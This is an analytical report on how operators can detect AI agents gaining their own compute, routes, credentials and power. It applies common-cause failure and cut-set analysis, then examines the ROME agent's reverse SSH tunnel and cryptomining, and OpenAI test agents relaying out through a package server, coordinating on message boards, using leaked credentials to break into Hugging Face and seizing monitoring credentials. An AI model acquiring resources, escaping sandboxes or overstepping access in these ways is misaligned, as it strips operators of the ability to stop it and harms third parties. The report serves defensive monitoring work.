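# Detecting when an AI system acquires its own power, network routes and credentials

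## Why shared dependencies matter for stopping an AI system

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act over many steps without a person directing each one. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and has the right to stop it. One operator may run thousands of copies of the same agent at once, spread over several data centres. Stopping one copy leaves the rest running, which can make the system seem impossible to switch off.

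Copies of an AI system in different buildings may still draw on one cloud account, send all their traffic through one network gateway, or need fresh credentials from one server every hour. (A credential is a password, token or key that proves to a service who is asking and what they may do.) A shared dependency is anything that several copies all need, so that losing it stops them all. As long as the operator can withdraw at least one dependency that every copy needs, the number of copies hardly matters for stopping the system.

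An AI system diversifies when it adds a second source of something it needs, so that losing the first no longer stops it. An agent that acquires its own computing power, network routes, credentials or electricity may be reducing its dependence on its operator. The operator can still act if somebody notices early enough. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. The study also found no clear consensus on which warning signs are best.

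### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have worked on shared dependencies since the 1970s, but to keep a plant running rather than to stop it. They install two pumps where one would do, then worry about any event that could disable both, which they call a common-cause failure. In 1975, K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model, the simplest way to quantify such failures. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Rausand and Lundteigen call the model perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries.

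Let Q be the probability that one unit fails in some period. The model splits Q in two. A share β of a unit's failures comes from a cause that strikes every unit at once, and the remaining share, 1−β, strikes that unit alone. Two redundant units are then both down if the common cause strikes, which has probability βQ, or if each happens to fail by itself, which has probability (1−β)Q multiplied by itself. The total is about

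βQ + ((1−β)Q)²

If Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the common-cause part is 0.001 and the independent part is 0.009² = 0.000081, so the probability that both units fail is about 0.00108. If the units were fully independent, it would be 0.01² = 0.0001. The pair therefore fails nearly eleven times as often as it would with fully independent units, and the common cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of the failure probability.

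Adding a third unit shrinks the independent part to less than one in a million, but the total barely moves, to 0.0010007. With a hundred units it would still be 0.001. No number of copies brings the total below βQ. Rausand and Lundteigen show the same thing with two periodically tested safety systems, one that needs at least one of its two channels to work and one that needs at least two of its three. The independent term is three times larger in the three-channel system, while the common-cause term is identical in both.

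Under the international standard IEC 61508, engineers estimate β by answering 37 questions about a safety system. The result is between 0.01 and 0.1 for sensors and for end devices such as valves. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, gives values from 0.30 for a system with the worst rating on every count down to about 0.001 for one with the best. It gives the most weight to operating procedures and the physical separation of the units. These values are uncertain. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores in the IEC checklist look arbitrary and are unexplained.

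The model is also crude, since it allows only for one unit failing or all of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes in a handbook for its risk analysts that plant owners have mostly replaced it with finer models, though it remains useful where data are scarce. The handbook also describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant, where pumps driven by electric motors and pumps driven by steam turbines both failed because they shared a weakness in their packing, the material that seals the shaft.

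The floor at βQ is a nuisance to a plant engineer, but it helps an operator who wants to stop every copy of an AI system, because one shared failure can stop many copies at once. Separation and dissimilarity, which score well on Humphreys' checklist, can make this harder.

### Cut sets

An operator that has decided to stop a system chooses which common cause of failure to trigger, so it needs a list of the specific shared dependencies. The probability that a common cause occurs, β, is of little further use because it combines the causes that the engineers could not list.

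An analyst can use a fault tree to find which dependencies must be removed to stop an AI system. The analyst writes one event at the top and works down through AND and OR gates to the basic events that would cause it. AIChE's glossary entry *Minimal Cut Set Approach* defines a minimal cut set as the smallest combination of component and human failures that causes the top event if they all occur. In a chemical plant, the top event might be an explosion. For an AI system, it is "every copy has stopped", and a minimal cut set is a set of dependencies that stops every copy if all of them are removed, but not if any one is left in place.

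Suppose one copy of an agent runs at cloud provider A and another at provider B. One account, P, pays for both, and both renew their credentials from one issuer, K. Each copy stops if it loses P, K or its own provider. There are therefore three ways to stop both copies: removing P, removing K, or removing both A and B.

The system then gains a second payer, P2, and later a second issuer, K2. Either copy can use either payer and either issuer. Suppose the operator controls A, P and K, but not B, P2 or K2.

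| Arrangement | Cut sets | Can the operator stop everything alone? |
|---|---|---|
| One payer, one issuer | {P}, {K}, {A, B} | Yes, through P or through K |
| Second payer added | {K}, {P, P2}, {A, B} | Yes, through K |
| Second issuer added as well | {P, P2}, {K, K2}, {A, B} | No |

In the last row, every cut set has two members, and the operator controls only one of them. Even if the operator removes A, P and K at once, the copy at B will keep running, paid for through P2 and using credentials issued by K2.

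The middle row shows why monitoring is needed. When the second payer appears, a shutdown drill would still succeed because K still works, but the operator has lost one of its two ways to stop the system with a single action. An alarm at that point leaves time to close P2 or at least to guard K. If the alarm comes only after K2 appears, it is too late for the operator to stop the system by itself.

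The number of cut sets also depends on which dependencies each copy can use. If the copy at A can use only P and K, and the copy at B only P2 and K2, then removing any one of A, P and K together with any one of B, P2 and K2 stops both copies, which makes nine cut sets of two. An operator holding K and P2 could stop both copies in this arrangement, but not in the pooled one. An inventory of accounts therefore has to record which of them each copy can use. A cut set also does not show how quickly the copies would stop. Withdrawing K stops a copy only when its current credential expires, and withdrawing P stops it only when the provider suspends the account for non-payment.

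### What the operator can still withdraw

A second member in a cut set is not harmful by itself. Many companies use two cloud providers so that an outage at one does not take down their service, and a company that signed both contracts can end them on the same day.

A resource is operator-held if the operator can withdraw it by its own action, without the system's cooperation. An operator can stop a system alone exactly when at least one cut set (a group of resources whose combined loss stops the system) consists entirely of operator-held members. For example, if a system runs on two clouds under contracts that the company's own staff signed, the clouds form a cut set of two, and the company can stop the system by withdrawing both. If the agent opened the second account itself, under a name that nobody at the company knows, the cut set has the same two members, but the company can't withdraw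 the second one by its own action.

Some cases are harder to classify. An account may be in the company's name while only the agent has the administrator password. A backup generator may be on the company's land while software that the agent runs controls its off switch. The operator holds both on paper but can't shut off either "without the system's cooperation".

A system can still be stopped after its operator loses sole control of it. Provider B can close an account, a court can order it closed, and a utility can disconnect a building. But the operator must find the right party and persuade it while the copies keep running. The system's dependencies may also be less separate than they look, as at Sequoyah. P and P2 could be cards from the same bank, or B could be reselling space in A's data centre. A shared dependency like this might help the operator stop the system, but the operator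 cannot plan on one it has not found.

### Four kinds of acquisition

A running copy of an AI system needs computing hardware (compute) and electricity. To act in the world, it also needs a network route and, for most services, credentials. The operator may control a shared source of any of these, and controlling one that every copy still needs is enough to stop the system. To escape the operator's reach, a system would have to diversify its sources of all four. Money is not listed separately because it matters here for what it buys.

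Compute is mostly rented. The provider sees who signs up, how they pay and how many processors they use, but it knows much less about what the processors are doing or whom the customer is acting for. The operator sees only the bills for its own accounts.

An operator can see network routes at the edge of its network, where firewalls and gateways record outgoing traffic. An agent may reach a forbidden destination through a relay (a machine or service that forwards traffic), in which case the operator's records show only the relay. Whoever hosts the relay can see where it sends the traffic. Once a copy of the agent runs outside the operator's network, the operator's network logs contain no record of it.

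An issuer can log each credential it hands out, and each service can log each use. Misuse of a signing key is harder to detect. A signing key is a secret number that an organisation uses to issue or approve credentials or software, and anyone with a copy can make new ones that look valid. These forgeries never pass through the issuer, so its log has no entry for them. Only the services that accept them have a record, and the forgery is discovered only if someone compares that record with the issuer's log.

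Power is the most physical of the four and the hardest to hide. The utility knows about a new connection, the permitting authority should know about new generators, neighbours hear turbines, and satellites can photograph the site.

No single party sees all of this. The cloud provider that opens an account for P2, for example, does not know that K2 exists. This is a reason to take seriously the recommendation from Somani and colleagues that governments improve information sharing between all parties, including the tracking of compute.

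### Why an agent would acquire anything

The best-known answer is that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot whose only measure of success is the number of games it wins against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so any plan that ends with somebody unplugging it scores badly. A robot that always takes the highest-scoring plan will therefore take one in which nobody unplugs it, even though its goal doesn't mention survival. It also has reason to acquire more computing power and money, because both would improve its chess. Since damage tends to strike one place at a time, it has reason to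 diversify as well, by spreading its data and its copies over several places so that the loss of any one matters less.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), generalizes this idea. It holds that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These means include self-preservation and acquiring resources, which an agent could use for backup systems, among other things. Bostrom adds that software able to duplicate itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal keeps running. Even an agent with a small goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count if doing so had no downside. In practice, cloud accounts cost money and the agent risks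 getting caught. Bostrom also grants that an agent may find ways to secure resources that would not occur to us, which is a reason for defenders to monitor the dependencies themselves rather than watch for any one trick.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the thesis conflates two claims: that certain resources would help with many goals, and that agents will pursue those resources. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law also matter. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. This is a real gap in the argument. Omohundro's robot behaves so badly because its designers gave it one goal and nothing to weigh against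 it.

Thorstad's evidence that language models are different is weaker. It includes GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, declining in conversation to give every living person tumours in order to speed up cancer research. A model's reply to a far-fetched question is a poor guide to what an agent does when it comes across an access key that would let it finish its job.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to close the gap with mathematics. They proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to states, a state that leaves more options open is at least as good a position to be in. Their model represents shutdown as a single state with no way out, so most reward assignments favour avoiding it. Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large, closed network of harmless states. Dreamland then offers more options than anywhere else, so by the same theorem most agents should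 tend to enter it and stay. So either the danger has a trivial fix, or counting options is a poor way to forecast behaviour.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two camps. Tarsney defines power as the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that an agent can bring about, and proves that on several versions of this definition an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. But many positions can't be ranked by power. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. If the agent scores one outcome 0 and the rest 1, its expected score is 1 with the first option and 11/12 with the second.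 If it scores one outcome 1 and the rest 0, its expected score is 1/9 with the first option and 1/4 with the second. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goal, which the observer does not know.

Tarsney concludes that the thesis is useful mainly for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. It may support few predictions where many parties hold some power and pursuing more takes substantial resources. An agent with a budget and a cloud account is in that ordinary situation, and no theorem gives the rate at which such agents will open second accounts.

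Much of this dispute, though, is about whether machines would take over the world, and an early warning can be justified by much less. Thorstad accepts that most of us pursue money to some degree. In the example with two providers, one extra payer and one extra issuer were enough to end the operator's sole control. The objection is a good reason not to treat every acquisition as evidence of a takeover plan, but the reasons to monitor acquisitions still hold.

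A simpler possibility is that the agent acquires a resource because its task needs one, without any concern for survival. It might find a relay to reach a website it can't otherwise access, or rent more processors to speed up a slow job. OpenAI's test agents did something like this in 2026, when they acquired routes and keys while pursuing test answers. Such acquisitions still change the cut sets. P2 is a second payer whatever the agent acquired it for, and the account stays open after the task ends unless somebody closes it.

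The pattern of what an agent acquires might distinguish the two motives. An agent trying only to finish its task should stop once it has what the task lacked, and has little reason to add a second source of something it already has. But an agent whose task is to keep a service running day and night does have a reason to add a second source.

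## The ROME training run: an outside tunnel found by a firewall

Teams affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained a coding agent named ROME. During the work, an agent opened a remote-access connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside address and used training processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked for these actions, and the coding tasks didn't require them, so the case doesn't fit the simple explanation that an agent acquires what its task lacks.

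Nearly everything known about the incident comes from a few paragraphs of *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report that Wang, Xu and colleagues posted on 31 December 2025 and revised four days later. The passage drew little attention until Alexander Long, who runs the AI research firm Pluralis, pointed it out on X in March 2026, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

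ROME has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely. ROME's attempts earned a positive reward only if the finished code passed all its unit tests, small programs that check whether code does what it should.

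### From firewall alert to tool call

The first sign was a burst of security alerts early one morning, after Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall recorded policy violations from the training servers. The team met urgently. Wang and colleagues mention attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network, and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

Mining is easier to recognise than most misuse because mining programs usually connect to a pool, a service that combines many miners' work and shares out the earnings. An Alibaba Cloud security product alerts customers when a server contacts a pool, and customers can then have Alibaba Cloud block the pool's address. It is unknown which rule flagged the training servers.

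The staff first took the alerts for a conventional security incident, such as misconfigured controls on outgoing traffic or an intruder in the servers. An intruder was a sensible guess, since people who break into cloud servers often mine cryptocurrency on them, and a break-in would also have explained the probing. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with system records and reinforcement learning logs. The suspicious outgoing traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. The model logs for those episodes showed the agent starting the tool calls that led to the traffic.

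Wang and colleagues don't include the remote-access connection, a "reverse SSH tunnel", in their list of alerts. They call it the most striking instance but don't explain how they found it. The firewall may have flagged it directly, or the team may have found it only after the other alerts led them to the logs.

### How much a match in time proves

Timing alone can be weak evidence that the agent caused the alerts. Suppose the agent runs code for a share f of the time, and k separate alerts have nothing to do with it. The probability that all k fall within those periods by luck is fᵏ. This is about 0.35 for ten alerts if f = 0.9, but only 0.000125 for three alerts if f = 0.05.

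A training run uses many copies of an agent at once, so at almost any moment at least one is running code, and f for the whole cluster is close to 1. An investigator therefore has to match each alert to the server it came from, and ideally to the one episode running there. The alerts also have to be separate events, so fifty alerts within a minute from one mining program count as roughly one. Wang and colleagues publish neither the number of alerts nor anything like f, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation for ROME.

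The tool calls are stronger evidence because they connect the traffic to something the agent did, but an investigator can use them only if the operator has kept them. In one mode, ROME's training system passed every request from the agent to the underlying model through a proxy. Each request contained the full history of the episode, so a proxy like that is a convenient place to keep a record.

Other operators may have less evidence. According to the security company Elastic, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can produce an event log with session and sequence identifiers, but users have to turn it on, and by default it leaves out prompts and the arguments of tool calls. An investigator with only the default log could match alerts to tool calls by time but couldn't see which commands the agent ran.

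### Connections that start inside

SSH, or Secure Shell, is a standard way for administrators to log in to a remote machine and run commands on it over an encrypted connection. Normally the administrator's machine starts the connection. A company can block outsiders with an ingress filter, a firewall rule that rejects connections started from outside. The filter still has to let replies in, or nobody inside could load a web page, so it usually checks which side started a connection and allows traffic in both directions if an inside machine did.

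In a reverse SSH tunnel, a machine inside the network connects to one outside, and someone at the outside end can then send requests back through the open connection. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not prevent this.

A firewall that also monitors outgoing traffic can record where the connection goes, how long it lasts and how much data passes each way, although encryption hides the content. How suspicious the connection looks depends on the machine. An engineer's laptop may connect to unfamiliar addresses every day, and technicians use reverse tunnels to maintain equipment behind other people's firewalls.

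A training server has fewer reasons to connect to an unfamiliar address. Wang and colleagues had filtered out reinforcement-learning tasks that relied on unreliable outside services, so a long-lived connection from one of the remaining tasks should have stood out. An operator can therefore list the few addresses that training needs and block all others, or at least raise an alert when the server contacts one. The operator also has to watch the routes it permits. In a larger incident in 2026, described by the Cloud Security Alliance, OpenAI's test agents started in an environment whose only way out was a proxy for fetching software packages.

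The tunnel alone did not put the agent beyond Alibaba's control, because the agent was still using Alibaba's servers and mining on processors the team already had. Switching off those servers would have closed the tunnel and stopped the mining. The larger risk was that someone at the far end might send in commands or take out files, and that mined coins might pay for computing elsewhere. Wang and colleagues write that the agent "established and used" the tunnel, but they don't say what it used the tunnel for. They also don't identify who controlled the outside address, which is a serious gap because a tunnel needs a machine at the other end to accept the connection.

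### Processor use and training curves

Wang and colleagues mention only the firewall as having detected the mining, which showed up as network traffic. A simple alarm for high processor use might have missed the mining on these servers, because training also keeps processors busy and a fully loaded chip looks much the same whichever program is running. An alarm on each sandbox would have had a better chance, since a sandbox for editing files and running tests should rarely need heavy computation. ROME's sandbox manager could report the resource use of any running sandbox, so the raw data for such an alarm was available.

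The first signal came from firewall alerts, not from the training curves, which plot measures such as average reward as training proceeds. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* misreported this when it said the behaviour "wasn't seen in the training stage", since the alerts came from the training servers. Wang and colleagues also did not claim that the curves contained no trace of the behaviour.

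A reward curve is unlikely to reveal the mining, though, because an attempt that fixed a bug and also mined coins would earn the same reward as one that only fixed the bug. The lost processor time might have slowed training, but ordinary faults also slow training.

### Why the agent did it

The Block wrote that the agent "apparently decided on its own" that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* gave the same explanation but left out "apparently". Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the case to Bostrom's thesis that AI systems will seek resources whatever their goals, which would make ROME a textbook example.

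The press claim that the agent wanted more resources for its task is a guess. Wang and colleagues do not report that the agent decided to seek them. They call the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. The word "instrumental" may have led reporters to infer a plan, but side effects are not planned, and Wang and colleagues also write that the tasks did not require the behaviour. Their records of an agent's attempts could include its written reasoning, but they quote none from these episodes.

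Live Science also suggested that the agent mined to achieve a high score, and Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* offered a similar explanation in terms of rewards. Mining passes no unit tests, so it is hard to see how it could have raised the score directly. But reinforcement learning might have kept the habit alive by accident. The team started from a method called REINFORCE, which adjusts the model in the direction

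R(τ) ∇ log π(τ)

Here τ is one attempt, R(τ) is its reward, π(τ) is the probability that the model assigned to what it wrote in that attempt, and ∇ gives the direction of change that raises log π(τ) fastest. Since log π(τ) is a sum with a term for every piece of text the model wrote, the same reward multiplies every term. A pointless tunnel in a successful attempt would become more likely along with the useful edits.

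The team's final method divides an attempt into chunks that each end in a tool call, and gives less weight to chunks further from the result. That should weaken the effect without removing it. This mechanism could explain why the behaviour came back, but not why it began, and there is no direct evidence that it operated here.

Something in the training material might have started the behaviour. Wang and colleagues drew tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories and from terminal sessions on developer forums, including some on system administration. They rule out task prompts that asked for tunnelling or mining as the cause, but they do not say whether they searched the files that the agent read for malicious instructions.

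A post on X that circulated in March 2026 as Alibaba's follow-up offered a more mundane explanation. Its writer said the model had been asked to investigate abnormal processor use on a server, and had simulated a mining program to create a suspicious process. If so, at least some of the apparent mining was a misguided simulation. But the writer also claimed that everything had happened in a strictly isolated sandbox and that monitoring had caught it immediately. Those claims are hard to reconcile with a tunnel to an outside address and violations that recurred over several runs. The Block asked Alibaba and the researchers for comment and received no immediate reply.

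It isn't certain that the agent was ROME. Wang and colleagues refer only to "the agent", in a section about assembling training data, and they also used larger models, including Anthropic's Claude, to generate such data. But they matched the alerts with reinforcement-learning logs and blamed reinforcement learning, which suggests the agent was the model in training.

### How often and for how long

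Wang and colleagues don't say when the incident happened, how many episodes there were, how long the tunnel stayed open, how many processors the mining used or how long it ran before the first alert. They describe frequency only as "a burst" of violations that recurred across "multiple runs". They say they analyzed the logs statistically, but the results they publish are three categories of problem (safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness) without any numbers.

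It is hard to design an alarm without knowing how many attempts involved tunnelling or mining. ROME trained on more than a million recorded attempts. If ten in a million had involved either, the base rate (how common the behaviour is among all attempts) would be 1 in 100,000, and if a thousand had, it would be 1 in 1,000. An alarm that caught every real case but wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless attempts would produce about a hundred false alerts for every real case at the lower rate, and about one at the higher rate.

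A columnist for the Australian newspaper The Age doubted the story partly because it gave so little detail about the mining (*The curious case of the AI bot that went rogue*, 2026, as copied by QOSHE). The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*, does not settle the matter. Its AI-generated explanation of why the case belongs in the monitor discusses a wrongful-death lawsuit, deleted emails and AI-powered toys, but not ROME.

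### What the team changed

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the researchers had added tighter restrictions, and Live Science wrote much the same. Semafor wrote that ROME "was stopped". Wang and colleagues describe neither a shutdown nor any new restriction on the sandbox or its outgoing traffic in their account of the incident.

The team instead describes new training data. They collected and generated risky scenarios, then built a system to insert them into otherwise harmless tasks. For example, a code-editing task might nudge the agent towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. Other tasks contained malicious files or misleading tool descriptions. For each task, the team produced an example of an agent finishing the work safely, to use in later training. They give no figure for how often agents opened tunnels or mined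 coins afterwards.

Such training may make tunnels rarer, but it relies on the model not to use an open route. To close the route without the model's cooperation, an operator needs a rule on outgoing traffic, enforced somewhere the agent can't change it. The team later deployed ROME in production, according to QOSHE's copy of the column.

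## OpenAI's test agents in 2026: new routes to the internet

During security tests on OpenAI's own servers in 2026, the company's agents got past a rule on outgoing traffic by sending traffic through a service that the rule allowed. Over about two months they found several routes to the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this in May, June and early July, but did not stop the tests for good until 19 July.

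On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report with a dated list of events. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff members and one from the research group Redwood Research conducted this outside study of the agents' messages and written reasoning. Both documents give times in UTC.

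The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. They needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use its own installation of Artifactory, a JFrog package server that fetches software from outside and passes it on. Agents on some research tasks could also read web pages through WebCache, an OpenAI-controlled service. OpenAI had deliberately made both services exceptions to the isolation, and agents turned them into routes out of the sandboxes.

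### The first relays

Agents had been leaving files on the package server since at least 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a database file that it couldn't reach, guessed that another agent might have it, and left a note on the server asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. They all used the same credential, which OpenAI had given them for installing software, so they could write to the server without breaking into anything.

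At 18:24 on 26 May, agents first used the package server as a relay to an outside address. That evening, agents on an unrelated research task, who could reach the web through WebCache, found six Hugging Face user credentials that anyone could read online. At 20:49 they set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform. Five minutes later they sent a Google search through it, looking for a file they had tried to download. At 21:08 they used that relay to set up another, which brought the number of known relays used or set up by OpenAI's agents from zero to three in under three hours.

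Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not describe any action that followed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the sighting among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

### The port-sweep alert

On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights on the package server. ExploitGym measures whether an agent can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the filters its products use to block dangerous security work, to measure the models' full capabilities.

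The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep inside the research network. In a port sweep, a program tries to connect to many machines or services in quick succession to find out which ones answer. Responders correctly traced the sweep to ExploitGym agents that were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

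OpenAI doesn't give its responders' reasons. A port sweep is normal in a hacking test, so they may have considered the matter settled once they traced it to the test. But each agent's task in ExploitGym was to attack one target program, and OpenAI's package server was not among the targets. Unlike Alibaba's staff, who first suspected an intruder, OpenAI's responders identified the agents at once, and this seems to have reassured them.

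### The outage and the rebuild

The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic knocked out the package server late on 4 July. After an alert on 5 July, this time responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised storage areas and add-on programs that could run commands, which meant somebody had administrator control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July. It also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw it knew about and reported that flaw to JFrog.

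These repairs closed one route but did not address why the agents kept looking for routes. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know of the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Its responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the information had not reached these leaders, who decided when to resume.

At 12:56 on 6 July, less than twelve hours after the rebuild, the new server rejected three requests for outside addresses. OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July. The first runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 that day, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached an outside website, a public bug tracker. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

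### The break-in, as Hugging Face saw it

OpenAI's list of events contains no alert between 8 and 18 July. On 9 July, agents took over a customer's application at the cloud provider Modal and used it as a more flexible relay. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. At 04:38 on 11 July, a Hugging Face server returned internal data to an agent, and by 16:07 an agent was running commands there. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

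Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security records, and a correlation between several signals revealed the intrusion. The intrusion spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

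The volume of activity was large. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's daily counts of the agents' actions:

| Date | Actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

About 44% of the total fell on Saturday 11 July. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, and quoted a finding that the agents made every destructive request to cloud services as a dry run, a simulation that changes nothing. A monitor that checked only for damage would have had little to detect, though thousands of failed attempts leave many traces.

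Hugging Face could tell that the intruder was an autonomous system of AI agents, but not which model it used or who ran it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data.

### The alert that stopped the tests

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity calls, which are requests to the systems that control what each user and program may do. Staff again traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37.

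The alert was correct, but the agents were still able to extend their access during the five and a half hours in between. Starting at 14:43, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of the machine their sandbox ran on, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. None of this contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, which was already over.

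On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised from this reply that the two incidents were one. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server, and each company had held part of the evidence for several days.

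### Counting the delays

| Date | Sign | OpenAI's response | Days to the breach (11 July) | Days to the decisive alert (19 July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | First relays; a team sees forbidden internet access at about this time | None described | 46 | 54 |
| 27 June | Port-sweep alert | Staff let the run continue | 14 | 22 |
| 5 July | Outage alert, after the server failed late on 4 July | Server rebuilt by 6 July, tests resumed on 7 July | 6 | 14 |
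| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None (no alert) | 3 | 11 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None (no alert) | 0 | 8 |
| 19 July | Alert on identity calls | Staff stop the tests, and link them to Hugging Face on 20 July | – | 0 |

The alert that ended the tests came 54 days after the first relay and 22 days after the port-sweep alert. For an early warning, the time left before the breach matters more. The port-sweep alert came 14 days before the breach and the outage alert six days before, and either left OpenAI ample time to stop a test running on its own computers.

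The failure was mostly in how OpenAI interpreted and escalated what it detected. OpenAI's staff or systems detected the agents' activity three times before the breach, and the last two times, responders who investigated found real evidence of compromise. But OpenAI had no rule that a run must stop when an agent has a route it should not have, and stay stopped until staff know why. On 27 June the staff closest to the evidence judged that the run could continue, and in July the people with more authority lacked some of the evidence.

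OpenAI's sensors failed in the most important week, giving no warning when agents got back onto the internet on 8 July or while they were inside Hugging Face. But OpenAI had restarted the tests after fixing only one flaw, and if it had handled the earlier alerts better, the lack of warning might not have mattered.

This criticism benefits from some hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how many port-sweep alerts it received in June, or how many were harmless. If responders were closing dozens of harmless alerts a week, the decision of 27 June looks more forgivable. It would still be hard to defend, because they had investigated this alert and knew that agents were using the package server to move through the network.

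### Relays as a warning sign

The relays on Hugging Face's platform were outside OpenAI's control, but the agents could reach them only through WebCache, which OpenAI did control. Closing WebCache would therefore have cut the agents off from the relays. In July, closing the package server would likewise have cut them off from the application at Modal. Closing both would have blocked all the known routes. OpenAI also controlled the processors that the agents ran on, so it could always have stopped the agents without another company's help.

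OpenAI could not be sure of stopping everything its agents had started. On 11 July, an agent left a small program running on Hugging Face's servers that waited for further commands. The program was not a copy of the model and would have had little to do once the agents stopped, but only Hugging Face could remove it.

The larger problem was that OpenAI's logs might show a connection to Hugging Face when the agent was really searching Google. The package server was a better place to look, because a server that fetches software has a short list of proper destinations. That list does not include a public bug tracker or the public relay service that agents contacted through the server on 4 June. An alarm on any destination outside the list would have worked whichever flaw the agents used, without anyone having to work out what the agents were trying to do.

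Such a list helps less with sites that have legitimate uses. AI researchers routinely download from Hugging Face, and the agents used its public datasets to store and pass on material. The direction of the traffic might have stood out there, because agents in a sealed test rarely need to write to outside sources, even if they may need to read from them. OpenAI says its agents first wrote a file to an outside platform at 20:04 on 26 May, so an alarm on outgoing writes could have fired on the same evening as the first relays.

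### How many agents took part

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents from 7 July. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board by 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work in teams. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to the public. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

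The base rate here is much higher than the one assumed for ROME, so a larger share of alerts would be real. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, so that the 1,200 participants were 6% of them. An alarm that caught every participant and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the other 18,800 agents would give 1,200 real alerts and about 19 false ones. An early warning has to work from the first few cases, when the rate is far lower, but the agents gathered quickly. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

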